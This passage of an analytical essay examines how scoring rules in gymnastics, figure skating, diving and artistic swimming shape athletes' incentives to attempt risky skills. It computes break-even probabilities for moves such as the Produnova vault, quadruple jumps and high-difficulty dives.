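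If the gymnast also loses 0.1 for bent knees every time she performs the harder skill, only 0.3 of the gain is left to offset falls, so at the higher deduction the skill is worth attempting only if it adds less than 30 percentage points to the risk of a fall. With the 0.5 deduction of 2005, the same gain of 0.4 would have justified up to 80 points of added risk for a gymnast whose start value was well below 10, and none for one already at the cap.

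These figures assume that a gymnast who falls keeps the points for difficulty, but that depends on how the fall happens. Under the 2006 women's code, a gymnast who falls on landing keeps them if her feet touch first, and otherwise the skill earns nothing. A gymnast who falls partway through a linked pair of skills also loses the bonus for linking them. Under the current men's code, FIG withholds the value of a skill if the gymnast falls before reaching a position from which he could at least swing onwards.

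Losing the value makes a large difference. Suppose a gymnast replaces a skill worth 0.3, which he never misses, with one worth 0.7, and a fall on the new skill costs both its value and the 1.0 deduction. Success gains him 0.4 and a fall loses him 1.3, so the tolerable risk p satisfies

0.4 × (1 − p) = 1.3 × p

and comes to about 24%, well below 40%. The gate does more to discourage the attempt than the rise in the fall deduction did. He loses up to another half point if the missed skill was the only one he had from a required group.

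Under the men's code, a gymnast who falls has 30 seconds to resume and may try the missed skill again for credit, unless it was a vault or, on most apparatus, the dismount. If the second try always succeeded, he would lose only the 1.0 deducted for the fall, and the tolerable risk would return to 40%.

### What changed in the 2025–2028 code

The men's code for 2025 to 2028 keeps the deductions at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for errors and 1.0 for a fall, but counts eight skills instead of ten. A ninth skill now earns nothing for its difficulty but can still incur deductions. FIG's men's technical committee reported mostly positive feedback on this reduction. The women's code changed little. In *FIG Women’s Code changes*, Rick Mc quotes the president of the women's committee, Donatella Sacchi, who defended the lack of change by saying that stability helps gymnasts compete for longer.

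According to Inside Gymnastics' *Breaking Down the 2028 Men’s Code of Points*, the value of the dismount now counts twice on pommel horse, rings, parallel bars and high bar, once as a skill and once as the award for its group. Under the rules of 2006 to 2011, any dismount worth 0.4 or more earned the same half point for its group. Replacing a 0.4 dismount with a 0.6 one added 0.2 to the score then and adds 0.4 now. The tolerable extra risk of a fall is therefore 40%, but would be 20% with the old group award.

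FIG paired this with a 0.1 bonus for a gymnast who lands a dismount of at least moderate difficulty without moving his feet, except on pommel horse. Since a small step loses 0.1, a motionless landing scores 0.2 more than one with a small step. If the harder dismount cuts his chance of a motionless landing from 80% to 30%, and he otherwise takes a small step, he loses 0.1 on average and can tolerate an extra fall risk of only 30%.

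The new code also raises the value of several high-bar releases, in which the gymnast lets go of the bar and catches it again. Gymnasts had largely dropped these releases because the risk outweighed the reward, and Inside Gymnastics expected the releases to return. Officials have used the table both to encourage attempts, as they did here, and to discourage them.

### Pricing a dangerous vault

The best-known example is the Produnova, a vault with two forward somersaults after the hands leave the table. *Handspring Double Front (Produnova)*, on the commentary site Balance Beam Situation, describes how gymnasts who had not mastered it could fall and still reach a vault final because its base value (the points a skill is worth before judges mark execution) was so high.

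FIG (2013) valued the Produnova at 7.0 and a Yurchenko vault with a double twist, common among elite gymnasts, at 5.8. This 1.2 gap exceeded the 1.0 deduction for a fall, so if all other deductions were equal, a gymnast who fell on every Produnova would outscore one who never fell on the double twist.

In 2017 FIG cut the Produnova's difficulty value to 6.4, the largest cut among the common vaults listed in FloGymnastics' *New Quad, New Rules*, but it lowered the others too. Rick Mc's *proposed changes in Vault values* (2016) explains that FIG had reduced the award for required groups by half a point on the other three apparatus and wanted vault scores to come down with them. When difficulty and execution are added, lowering every vault by the same amount doesn't change which one a gymnast should choose, so only the part of the Produnova's cut beyond what all the vaults shared could deter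 gymnasts from attempting it.

| Base value | 2013 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produnova | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Yurchenko, 2½ twists | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Yurchenko, 2 twists | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Produnova minus 2 twists | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

FIG cut the Produnova's value by 0.6, but by only 0.2 relative to the double twist. That was just enough to make a Produnova with a guaranteed fall score the same as a clean double twist, instead of higher. FIG's *Women's Artistic Gymnastics*, the skill tables for 2025 to 2028, keeps the gap between the two vaults' values at 1.0.

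A gymnast who cannot do a double twist has a stronger incentive to attempt the Produnova. Suppose her alternative is a handspring followed by a single tucked somersault, which is worth 3.6 in the 2025 table, and she would receive 9.0 for execution on either vault before any deduction for a fall. The easy vault scores 12.6, while a Produnova on which she lands feet first and then falls scores 14.0.

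The gate holds her back. Under the 2006 code, a vault that doesn't land feet first scores zero, with no marks for execution either. She therefore needs a 90% chance (12.6/14.0) of landing feet first to break even, assuming she then falls every time. If the Produnova were rough enough to lose another full point, she would need 97%. The gate deters gymnasts who might land on their backs, but one who can reliably land feet first has little reason to wait until she can do so without falling.

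Some people in the sport think officials shouldn't rely on difficulty values alone to discourage dangerous skills. In *Produnova downgraded from 7.0 to 6.4*, Rick Mc (2016), a long-time coach, wanted FIG to ban the vault for the time being or, failing that, to set its difficulty value so that a very dangerous performance had no chance of reaching a final. He doubted that the cut would be enough. Officials do ban some skills. They banned the Thomas salto, a twisting somersault on floor that ends in a forward roll, after several serious injuries, including the one that paralysed the Soviet gymnast Elena Mukhina in 1980.

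A ban also stops the few gymnasts who can do the skill safely, whereas a lower difficulty value may deter only those who can't. Suppose the skill is worth 0.8 more than the alternative, a fall loses 1 point, and trying the skill adds 5 percentage points to an expert's risk of falling and 60 to a novice's. Both gain on average by trying it. If officials halve the premium to 0.4, the expert still gains 0.35 on average, while the novice loses 0.2. The change also reduces the expert's lead. Lowering the value works only if the novice has the same alternative as the expert, because the premium is still large for someone whose next-best skill is worth much less.

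The American gymnast Simone Biles has been in the position of that expert. In 2019 FIG valued her new beam dismount, a double somersault with two twists, at 0.8, partly for the safety of gymnasts. Balance Beam Situation's *Simone’s Vault Value* (2021) calls that value "beyond the pale", but is less certain that FIG undervalued her Yurchenko vault with a double piked somersault, then worth 6.6. The women's code put that vault only 0.2 above the double front somersault (the Produnova), while the men's code put it 0.4 above, which suggests that FIG did undervalue it. But both codes put it 0.4 above a handspring vault with a double twist. Balance Beam Situation concludes that the tables are too illogical for precedent to settle much. The current women's table has her vault at 6.4 and the Produnova at 6.0, so that gap is now 0.4, as it was in the men's code.

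Once officials lower some skills' values for safety, the difficulty score reflects both how hard a skill is and how much officials want to see it. A gymnast who thinks her skill is undervalued then cannot tell which judgment to dispute. Basing the difficulty score only on difficulty and discouraging dangerous skills through a visible penalty, such as a larger deduction for falling on a listed skill, would avoid that confusion. It would also penalize only the gymnasts who fall.

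### College gymnastics keeps the ceiling

Women's college gymnastics in the United States has kept 10 as its top score. Its governing body, the NCAA, assigns each vault a start value of at most 10.0. For years the most common vault was the Yurchenko full, which has a straight-body back somersault with one twist. Gymnastics Coaching's *NCAA Code Modifications* (2015) reports that its start value would be 9.95 from the 2016 season.

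The incentive to attempt something harder was small. A college gymnast who adds another half twist to a vault gains 0.05, and the deduction for a fall is 0.5, so the harder vault is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of falling by no more than 10 percentage points. An extra 0.1 deduction on every second vault would also cancel the gain. In the 2025 elite table, the same half twist adds 0.4 and the deduction for a fall is 1.0, so the acceptable extra risk is four times as high.

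A gymnast could also recover the 0.05 without doing anything harder, at least by the elite table's reckoning:

| Vault | College start value, 2016 | Elite base value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yurchenko, straight, 1 twist | 9.95 | 4.2 |
| Yurchenko, tucked, 1½ twists | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Tsukahara, straight, 1 twist | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| Luconi, tucked | 10.0 | 3.6 |

The Tsukahara and the Luconi differ from the Yurchenko mainly in how the gymnast turns on the way to the table. By FIG's values, the Luconi is clearly easier than the vault the NCAA marked down, yet it kept its full start value. A change like this rewards variety at least as much as difficulty. Gymnasts who already have another vault ready should switch, but most of the others should keep their current one, because a twentieth of a point is a small gain for months of training and a few extra falls.

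Gymnastics Coaching described the rule before anyone had competed under it, so its report covers the incentive but not how gymnasts responded. Counting vaults by start value in the 2015 and 2016 seasons could show the response. The count would need to separate gymnasts who moved to a harder vault from those who only switched to a different one, because a rise in the number of vaults starting from 10.0 would be ambiguous on its own.

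## Pricing failed attempts: quadruple jumps in figure skating

Figure skating judges score every jump separately, so a skater can work out in advance what a failed attempt will earn. The hardest jumps are quadruple jumps, or quads, in which the skater turns four times in the air. Since 2010 the International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's world federation, has raised the value of quads, then cut it, and reduced the number of jumps in a programme.

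Every jump has a base value. Up to nine judges grade its execution from −5 to +5, and officials average the grades after dropping the highest and the lowest, as the ISU explains. Each grade adds or removes 10% of the base value, so a jump with base value B and average grade g earns

B × (1 + g/10)

When a skater falls, judges normally grade the jump −5, which halves its base value, and the skater loses another point from the total. A quad Salchow (a Salchow is one of six types of jump) has a base value of 9.70. It earns 14.55 with the top grade and 9.70 × 0.5 − 1 = 3.85 with a fall. A triple Salchow has a base value of 4.30 and earns at most 6.45.

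Difficulty and execution therefore multiply within a jump. The scores for all the jumps, spins and steps are then added up, along with marks for composition, presentation and skating skills. Because the scores are added, a fall on one jump doesn't lower the value of the next, so a skater can decide on each jump almost independently.

The product is lenient because its execution factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and never reaches zero. This works like the constant added to execution in the earlier calculation. On the straight success curve, it would raise the best difficulty from 0.5 to 0.75, where the average grade would be −2.5. The one-point deduction for a fall lowers the best difficulty somewhat.

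Scoring is even more lenient for jump combinations, because the grade applies only to the hardest jump. In September 2026, one junior fell on a triple Lutz followed by a triple toe loop. ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), the official score sheet, lists a base value of 10.10 for the combination and a score of 7.15 before the fall deduction.

### When a fall could beat a clean triple

Evan Lysacek of the United States won the 2010 Olympic title without a quad, ahead of Evgeni Plushenko of Russia, who landed quads. The ISU then raised the base value of the quad toe loop, the easiest quad, by only 5%, from 9.8 to 10.3, but skaters already received generous points for a failed quad.

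Under the ISU (2017) scale for the 2017–18 season, a quad Salchow had a base value of 10.5 points and lost 4.0 with the lowest grade, which was then −3. After a one-point deduction for the fall, it earned 5.5, while a triple Salchow graded 0 earned 4.4. A skater choosing between those two results should have tried the quad even if he was certain to fall, provided he could complete the four turns first.

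The anomaly was larger for the Lutz, the hardest type of jump after the Axel. Under the 2015–16 scale, a fallen quad Lutz earned 13.6 − 4.0 − 1 = 8.6 points, while a triple Lutz earned only 8.1 even with the best possible grade.

In 2018 the ISU changed several rules at once, which the skating journalist Philip Hersh described in *Balancing act*:

- It cut the base values of all the quads then in use, by nearly 8% for two of them and by more than 10% for the other three. The quad Lutz fell from 13.6 to 11.5, or about 15%.
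- It widened the grades from ±3 to ±5 and set −5 as the grade for a fall.
- It allowed skaters to repeat only one type of quad in a free skate (the longer of the two programmes in a competition) instead of two.
- It shortened the men's free skate by 30 seconds and cut its jump elements from eight to seven. An element is a single jump or a combination.

Lower base values alone would not have removed the anomaly. With a base value of 9.7 and the old loss of 4.0, a fallen quad Salchow would still have earned 4.7, more than a triple Salchow graded 0. The heavier penalty for falling reduced the score to 3.85.

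The new grades also changed how execution entered the score. Before 2018, one step up in grade was worth 1.0 on a quad Salchow and 0.7 on a triple, which is about 10% of the quad's base value but 16% of the triple's. The old rule was between adding execution and multiplying by it. Now a step is worth 10% of either jump's base value, and good execution earns more on a quad than it used to. The top score for a quad Salchow rose from 13.5 to 14.55 although its base value fell, and its lead over a triple with the top grade grew from 7.0 points to 8.1. For the Lutz, the lead barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.4. The reform made quads less attractive to skaters who often fell on them, but it did little to discourage the best jumpers and sometimes encouraged them to attempt quads.

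It was briefly unclear how much a fall lowers a jump's grade. Alexander Lakernik, then an ISU vice-president, told Hersh that judges should start from the +1 or +2 the jump would have earned and subtract 5, which gives −4 or −3. At −3, a fallen quad Salchow would earn 5.79 after the deduction, more than the 5.59 for a triple graded +3. Ted Barton, one of the creators of the judging system, said that judges had lately given the lowest grade available. Judges still mark falls this way, and nearly every grade for a fall on the recent score sheets is −5.

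### What chance of landing justifies a quad

Suppose a skater can count on a clean triple Salchow and is considering a quad. If p is the chance of landing it with a grade of 0, and every miss is a fall after four full turns, the quad earns 9.70p + 3.85(1 − p) on average. Setting this equal to the triple's score gives

p = (triple − 3.85) / 5.85

A skater needs about an 8% chance of landing a quad for its expected score to match that of a triple graded 0, and about a 30% chance to match a triple graded +3. In 2017–18, the break-even probability against a triple graded 0 was below zero, meaning that even a failed quad scored more than the triple.

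The same calculation gives quite different answers for other jumps. Yamaguchi and Sakurai (2025) list the base values below in *Comparisons of angular momentum at takeoff in six types of jumps*.

| Jump | Triple | Quad | Break-even, triple graded 0 | Break-even, triple graded +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toe loop | 4.20 | 9.50 | 8% | 30% |
| Salchow | 4.30 | 9.70 | 8% | 30% |
| Loop | 4.90 | 10.50 | 10% | 34% |
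| Flip | 5.30 | 11.00 | 12% | 37% |
| Lutz | 5.90 | 11.50 | 17% | 43% |
| Axel | 8.00 | 12.50 | 38% | 71% |

A fourth turn more than doubles the base value of a toe loop but adds only 56% to an Axel, which already has an extra half turn. A skater with a good triple Axel therefore needs to be very sure of landing a quadruple Axel before trying one, and nobody landed that jump in competition until 2022. Under this scale, skaters who want to add a quad have a strong reason to start with the toe loop or the Salchow.

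These thresholds depend on the assumptions. A skater whose triples earn +3 may do good quads too. If the landed quad Salchow also earned +3, the threshold would drop from 30% to 20%. If instead the skater fell on one triple in twenty and earned +3 on the rest, it would drop from 30% to 26%.

Incomplete rotation has the opposite effect. A jump short by between a quarter and half a turn receives 80% of its base value (U.S. Figure Skating, 2025), and judges lower the grade as well. An under-rotated quad Salchow with a fall earns 2.88 after the deduction, which raises the threshold against a +3 triple to 40%. If the jump is short by half a turn or more, officials treat it as a triple. With a fall it then earns 1.15 and the threshold is 52%, so a skater needs to know how his attempts fail as well as how often.

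But not every flawed quad ends in a fall. Lev Lazarev, who won the junior event in September 2026, under-rotated a quad flip but stayed on his feet. The jump earned 7.33 points, more than the 6.89 for a fully rotated triple flip graded +3. Counting such a jump as a failure would understate the value of attempting a quad.

Late in the programme, a fallen quad can still outscore a clean triple. The last three jump elements of a free skate get a 10% bonus on their base value, and a fall does not reduce that bonus, so it in effect rewards the attempt. In November 2025 Yuma Kagiyama of Japan fell on a late quad toe loop, which earned 5.70 before the fall deduction, according to the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2025), and 4.70 after it. A triple toe loop graded 0 would have earned 4.62 in the same place. For a late quad Salchow, the bonus lowers the chance of landing the jump needed to match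 the expected score of a +3 triple from 30% to about 21%. The ISU could fix this by applying the bonus after the grade, or by withholding it when the skater falls.

At Skate America in November 2025, Mikhail Shaidorov of Kazakhstan had the best free skate even though he under-rotated and fell on two of his five quads. According to the ISU's score sheet, those two jumps earned 3.40 and 3.56 points after deductions. Plain triples of the same types would have earned 5.30 and 4.62, so he lost about 3 points on the failed quads (ignoring the limits on repeated jumps). His quad Lutz earned 14.29, about 7 points more than a triple Lutz of the same quality, and that gain was more than twice his loss from the two falls.

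Three months later Shaidorov won the Olympic title after the favourite, Ilia Malinin of the United States, made errors. In October 2026 the same approach failed. The Winnipeg Free Press' *Olympic champ Shaidorov only 10th as Siao wins figure skating Grand Prix* (2026) describes a free skate in which he fell twice, once on a quad, and under-rotated his other three quads. He had the lowest score of the day and dropped from fourth to tenth. A single fall lowers a score only a little, but a skater who builds a programme around quads still has to land some of them.

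### Balance against progress

Fabio Bianchetti, who chaired the ISU's technical committee for singles and pairs, wanted the 2018 changes to restore a balance between athletic and artistic skating and to win back the sport's lost popularity. He thought a jump that ended in a fall should still earn some points, because the rules should account for the risk of a hard jump, though he said others wanted it to earn none.

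Some opponents, including Barton, agreed about balance. But Barton saw quads as the measure of how far the sport has come, like times in the 100 metres and heights in the high jump. Alex Ouriashev, who coached the Olympic silver medallist Shoma Uno, objected to lower base values and compared quads to the diamonds in a ring, which everyone looks at instead of the metal. The skater Vincent Zhou expected the penalty for falling to make people more cautious, but he supported the limit on repeats because a free skate with six or more quads left little room for anything else. His coach, Tom Zakrajsek, liked the limit because few skaters ever learn even one quad, and it would help those with only one compete with those who had several.

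Lowering the value of quads gives skaters less reason to attempt any quad, including their first. A limit on repeats leaves the first quad as valuable as before and affects only skaters who already have several. An official who worries about crowded programmes but wants skaters to keep learning quads should therefore prefer the limit.

The advocates of balance have a fair point about the scoring. In a men's free skate, the marks for composition, presentation and skating skills are capped at a total of about 100 points, while the technical score has no fixed ceiling. At the Grand Prix Final in December 2025, Malinin landed seven quads in seven jump elements. He scored 146.07 for technical elements and 92.17 for the other three marks combined, according to the ISU's sheet. Perfect scores on those three would have added less than 8 points, about what a skater gains by replacing one excellent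 triple with an excellent quad.

### Did skaters try fewer quads after 2018?

The best jumpers did not attempt fewer quads after the cuts. Nathan Chen of the United States tried six in eight jump elements at the 2018 Olympics, before the cuts, and Malinin tried seven after them. The coaches' fear that lower values would hold the sport back looks exaggerated for the best jumpers, whose incentives the reform had barely weakened. These examples are much weaker evidence about skaters who land a quad one time in three.

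Rauer, Pape and colleagues (2022), in *Figure skating*, counted the jumps of the top five men and women at the European and World Championships from 2005 to 2019. The men's average rose from less than one quad to more than three. At the World Championships, it rose by only 0.03 a year until 2011, then by 0.44 a year from 2012 to 2019.

Rauer and colleagues think rule changes were the main reason, because the changes increased the incentive for complex jumps, and the timing fits the higher values of 2010. But they did not test that explanation against others, such as better training and skates. Their figures suggest that the rules are only part of the explanation and that who was competing also mattered a great deal. At the European Championships, under the same scoring, the number of quads grew by just 0.12 a year from 2012.

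The study can't show what happened after 2018 either, because only the 2019 championships fell under the new rules. The counts also leave out falls and under-rotated jumps, so they measure successful quads, not attempts. If skaters had responded to the heavier penalty by giving up the quads they usually missed, attempts would have fallen but these counts would hardly have changed.

Women's results point towards skill as an explanation. The first quads among the top five women in the data came in 2019, the season after the ISU cut their value. Younger skaters were also improving. *Jumping Performance Development in Junior Single Figure Skating at International Championships* (Stehlin, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2025) examined the free skates of the top five juniors at two annual events from 2005 to 2020. Quads were largely absent before 2012 and then became more common, though still rare,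 while doubles declined. This study also leaves out falls, and it fits a single straight line to the years from 2012 to 2020, which would hide any change of direction in 2018.

More recent winners have included quads. Shaidorov's free skate at Skate America had five and Kagiyama's had three. According to the ISU, the best free skate at the European Championships in January 2026, by Nika Egadze of Georgia, had four, and Malinin's at the World Championships in March had five. Winners are a poor sample, though, because a skater whose quads fail usually doesn't win.

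The 2018 cuts offer a better test because they lowered the value of the quad Lutz more than that of the quad flip. Hersh noted in *New math* that the Lutz was worth 1.3 points more than the flip when Chen landed his first quad Lutz in 2016. The gap is now 0.5. General progress should have raised attempts at both jumps, but if skaters respond to point values, those who had both should have shifted from the Lutz towards the flip after 2018. Researchers could check this from the official score sheets, which mark falls and under-rotated jumps. They would need to count quads as a share of jump elements, since the men lost a jump element in the same year.

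### Fewer jumps, and a harsher price for falling

The ISU has again cut the number of jump elements in the free skate, from seven to six for the 2026–27 season. Slater (2026) reports in *ISU Congress 2026* that one of the six must be an Axel and that skaters now also perform a choreographic spin, which they can design fairly freely.

This cut forces a skater with seven quads to give one up, but a skater with four quads and three triples will drop a triple. Malinin's lowest-scoring jump element at the Grand Prix Final was a quad loop, worth 13.65, and Egadze's at the European Championships was a triple Lutz, worth 6.74. If each had left out that element, Malinin's advantage would have shrunk by about 7 points, and Egadze's programme would have gone from four quads in seven elements to four in six. The cut can therefore reduce a quad specialist's lead while making quads a larger part of other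 skaters' programmes. It does not change the break-even for any jump that remains.

The new scale of values, which the ISU (2026) published on 2 June, apparently doesn't give skaters a reason to swap a quad for a triple either. Slater describes small adjustments to triples and quads in *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating*, but the junior score sheet from September has the same base values as the season before for every triple and quad on it, including 9.70 for the quad Salchow and 11.50 for the quad Lutz. A combination spin at the highest level did rise, from 3.50 to 4.20, and the choreographic sequence rose from 3.00 to 3.50. Jumps therefore make up a slightly smaller share of the total, but every skater has to spin whichever jumps they choose.

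Judges are also meant to grade more strictly this season, according to Golden Skate's *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season*. This could unintentionally encourage riskier jumps. A fall already receives the lowest grade, so stricter judges can take points only from landed jumps. If every landed jump lost one grade, a skater would need a 27% chance of landing a quad Salchow for it to match, on average, the triple that used to earn +3, down from 30%.

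Officials have considered a much larger change. *Figure skating officials weigh major changes in rules, schedule* (Hersh, January 2026) reported a proposal that a jump ending in a fall should keep only 20% of its base value. Another proposal would replace the two current programmes with a technical one with at most four jump elements and an artistic one with no jumps. Both proposals could take effect in 2027–28.

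The fall rule would be nearly a success gate. The table shows the break-even probability for a quad Salchow under several ways of scoring a fall.

| Treatment of a fallen quad Salchow | Points left | Break-even, triple graded 0 | Break-even, triple graded +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 3.85 | 8% | 30% |
| 20% of base value, no further deduction | 1.94 | 30% | 47% |
| 20% of base value, minus 1 point | 0.94 | 38% | 53% |
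| No value, minus 1 point | −1.00 | 50% | 62% |

Hersh wrote that the whole package could be called the "Malinin Rules" because it would reduce Malinin's advantage. The limits on jumps would do that, but the fall rule would mostly affect other skaters. Malinin would have lost no points under it for his seven clean quads in December. If the one-point deduction stayed, a skater who lands 90% of quad Salchows would lose 0.3 points per attempt on average, and would still score far more with the quad than with a +3 triple. For a skater who lands 40%, the quad now earns 0.6 points more than that triple on average, but under the proposal it would earn 1.15 points less. The rule would discourage skaters who are still learning the jump from trying it in competition. Spectators would see fewer falls, but probably fewer skaters would be able to challenge the best jumper.

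The ISU has not applied the 20% rule for falls this season. On the September score sheet, a fully rotated triple Axel with a fall still earned 4.00 of its 8.00 points before the deduction. Another part of the January plans has gone ahead. Golden Skate reports that a new Grand Prix semi-final will count towards the world rankings from 2027–28. The 2026–27 rules do not settle whether the ISU will adopt the 20% rule later.

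Leading men have kept trying quads under the new limit. Malinin opened his free skate at the NHK Trophy in November with a quad flip, made an error on it and won anyway, according to TSN's *American skater Malinin recovers from early error to win NHK Trophy* (2026). News reports like this one contain little information about how many quads the whole field attempts.

In the junior men's event in September, five of the top six skaters tried 11 quads between them and fell once, while the skaters from 7th to 22nd tried none. Lazarev won with five quads in six jump elements, although the runner-up, who tried one quad, had higher marks for composition, presentation and skating skills.

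Hiro Kaewtathip of Thailand came fourth without a quad. His programme had a total base value of 62.76, almost the same as the 62.44 of Vasil Barakhouski, who tried two quads and finished fifth. Judges' grades added 9.71 points to Kaewtathip's elements and 0.20 to Barakhouski's.

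## Multiplying difficulty by execution: diving and artistic swimming

Diving multiplies difficulty by judges' marks that go down to zero, so a diver whose dive fails completely gets nothing, while a skater who falls keeps half of the jump's base value. At the Olympics and world championships, World Aquatics uses seven judges instead of five. Officials drop the two highest and two lowest marks, so the score still uses the sum of three.

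Suppose a man averages 8.5 on an inward dive with 2½ somersaults from the 3-metre springboard. Its difficulty is 3.0, so it scores 25.5 × 3.0 = 76.5. He is considering a forward dive with 4½ somersaults, which has a difficulty of 3.8. To match his usual score, he needs marks that add up to 76.5/3.8 = 20.1, an average of about 6.7. His marks can be 21% lower on the harder dive without reducing his score, a drop from "very good" to just above "satisfactory" on the judges' scale.

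Harder dives may also fail more often. The referee declares a dive failed, and it scores zero, if the diver's feet go in first on a headfirst dive or if a twist is off by 90 degrees or more. If the man averages 8 on the harder dive when it works, he can fail it on up to 16% of attempts and still average at least as many points as he would with the easier dive.

### How the difficulty table sets the trade

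Under World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2024), a dive's difficulty is the sum of values for its somersaults, body position, twists and approach, and for whether the diver can see the water before entering it. The forward dive above gets 3.5 for somersaults and 0.3 for approach. The inward dive gets 2.2 for somersaults, 0.5 for the pike position (bent at the hips with straight knees) and 0.3 for approach.

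The gaps between these values determine how much worse a diver can perform a harder dive and still match the score of an easier one. The table shows some choices on the 3-metre springboard for a diver who averages 8.5 on the easier dive.

| Easier dive | Harder dive | Average needed on the harder dive |
|---|---|---|
| Forward 3½, tuck (2.8) | Forward 3½, pike (3.1) | 7.7 |
| Forward 3½, tuck (2.8) | Forward 4½, tuck (3.8) | 6.3 |
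| Inward 2½, pike (3.0) | Forward 4½, tuck (3.8) | 6.7 |
| Forward 4½, tuck (3.8) | Forward 4½, pike (4.2) | 7.7 |

A diver who adds a somersault can lose many more execution marks without lowering the total score than one who switches from tuck to pike. Difficulty on the 10-metre platform runs from 1.3 to 4.8, so an average execution mark of 2.3 on the hardest dive would earn about as much as 8.5 on the easiest.

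The formula starts every 3-metre dive at 1.0, before counting any somersaults. If World Aquatics subtracted that 1.0 from every dive, the man in the example would need an average of only 6.1 on the harder dive instead of 6.7. The constant therefore slightly discourages risky dives, though the rules don't describe it as a safety measure.

The same increase in difficulty also counts for less on a dive that is already hard. In high diving, where men jump from 27 metres, the British diver Aidan Heslop replaced a dive of difficulty 6.2 in 2023 with one of 6.6, which has four somersaults and four twists from a backward start. If he averaged 8.5 on the old dive, he would need 8.0 on the new one to get the same score. On the springboard, a diver with the same 8.5 average who went from 3.8 to 4.2, also an increase of 0.4, would need only 7.7.

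Heslop's margin for error was therefore about half a mark, on a dive he could hardly practise. His training tower was only 20 metres high, so he usually left out one somersault. He had done the full dive only twice before he first competed with it, at a World Cup, and World Aquatics (2023) reported that the dive "didn't supercharge his score". His rival Constantin Popovici of Romania had a dive of difficulty 5.8, which with marks of 9.0 would have scored about the same as a 6.6 dive with marks of 7.9.

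World Aquatics also restricts which dives can make up a programme. On the springboard, women's five dives must come from five different groups, men's six must cover the same five groups, and nobody may repeat a dive. The choice between an inward and a forward dive above is therefore realistic only for a man's sixth dive. Without these rules, a diver who performed one hard dive very well could enter it in every round. For juniors in high diving, World Aquatics (2026) assigns a difficulty of 2.5 to two of their four dives.

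### Declared difficulty and base marks

Artistic swimming, formerly called synchronised swimming, began multiplying difficulty by execution across whole routines only in 2023. Before that, judges scored routines out of 100, with 30% for execution, 30% for difficulty and 40% for artistic impression. María José Bilbao, a Spanish judge and former coach, recalls in Inside Synchro's *Inside the Creation and Ongoing Evolution of Artistic Swimming's Hybrid Difficulty Table* that judges knew which movements were harder but had no values for them. She chaired the group that sorted leg movements into families, such as thrusts and rotations, and gave each movement a numerical value.

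Coaches now hand in a card before the competition that lists every element in order, with its difficulty. An element can be a required technical movement, an acrobatic lift or throw, or a hybrid, which is a sequence of leg movements that swimmers perform head down while holding their breath. Five judges mark each element from 0 to 10, officials drop the highest and lowest marks, and the element earns

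difficulty × average mark × factor

where the factor is a constant that World Aquatics sets for each type of element. Officials add up the elements, subtract points for poor synchronisation and add a separate score for artistic impression, as Inside Synchro's *What Is Changing With The New Artistic Swimming Rules?* explains. For example, World Aquatics' *Women's Duet Technical Final* (2024), the score sheet from the world championships in Doha, shows a Chinese hybrid with a difficulty of 10.65, an average mark of 8.25 and a factor of 0.4. It earned 35.15 points.

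Officials called technical controllers check whether the swimmers do what their card lists. If any declared part of a hybrid is missing, the hybrid's difficulty drops to a base mark. Inside Synchro's *Changes to the Hybrid Difficulty and to the Factors* (2023) gives this mark as 0.5 for every hybrid from June 2023. In the Doha final, Mexico earned 32.55 points for one hybrid with a difficulty of 10.5. The controllers gave Mexico's other hybrid a base mark, so it earned 1.43 points, although the judges gave it an average of 7.2 for execution.

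The base mark adds a success gate to the product, and the gate is severe because one missed movement removes the value of all the others. Suppose a duet can choose between a hybrid of difficulty 9.0 that it never misses and one of 10.5 that would get the same marks. The break-even probability p satisfies

10.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 9

and comes to 85%. If the harder hybrid also lowered the average mark from 7.75 to 7.5, the duet would need the controllers to credit it 88% of the time.

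### Why teams chose difficulty

Teams responded to the new rules by making their routines more difficult. Rotations had the highest values, and according to Inside Synchro's *Understanding the Difficulty of Free Hybrids in Artistic Swimming*, coaches could list rotations of levels 5 to 9 as often as they liked. At some competitions, swimmers performed hybrids that consisted of one movement repeated more than ten times.

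Bilbao thinks this was unnecessary. She points out that a difficulty of 8 with an execution of 2 makes 16, as does a difficulty of 2 with an execution of 8. That is right, but it doesn't make difficulty and execution equally easy to raise. A team with marks of 8 can improve them by at most 25%, while the first table set no ceiling on difficulty. Bilbao would rather see a difficulty of 4 with marks of 10, which makes 40. A team with a difficulty of 8 beats that with any mark above 5, and none of the 21 hybrids that the controllers credited in the Doha final had an average mark below 6.9.

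The table also made repetition the easiest way to add difficulty. In early 2023, replacing a level 4 rotation with a level 6 one added 0.10 to a hybrid, but performing another level 6 rotation added 0.65. Judges give one mark for the whole hybrid, so the extra rotation reduces the score only if it lowers that mark or leads to a base mark.

The best number of repetitions depends on how fast the marks fall. Going from n repetitions to n + 1 multiplies the difficulty by (n + 1)/n. If each repetition lowers the mark by 10%, the product is highest at nine or ten repetitions, and if each lowers it by 5%, at 19 or 20. So teams with more than ten were sensible if another repetition lowered their marks by less than about 10% and they could still complete the hybrid. This is the product optimum from the earlier calculation, but on this curve it was far from what officials wanted to watch.

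The Doha score sheet suggests that marks fell slowly as difficulty rose. Among the 21 credited hybrids, the highest difficulty was 37% above the lowest, but the highest average mark was only 19% above the lowest. Israel, Spain and Great Britain, in that order, declared the most combined difficulty for their two hybrids and earned the most hybrid points. All nine duets with both hybrids credited got lower marks for the later one, including the six that had put the harder one first, so tiredness may have lowered the marks more than difficulty did. These were finalists, though, and weaker duets might have lost more.

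The required elements in the same final show the choice of difficulty more clearly. Each of the five has a harder version and an easier one, and swimmers who declare one and perform the other score zero. The 12 duets chose the harder version 59 times out of 60. The exception was Spain, which chose the easier version of one element, with a difficulty of 2.1 instead of 2.3, and earned 12.88 points for it. Every other duet earned more than that with the harder version, even Uzbekistan, which came last and had lower marks than Spain on that element.

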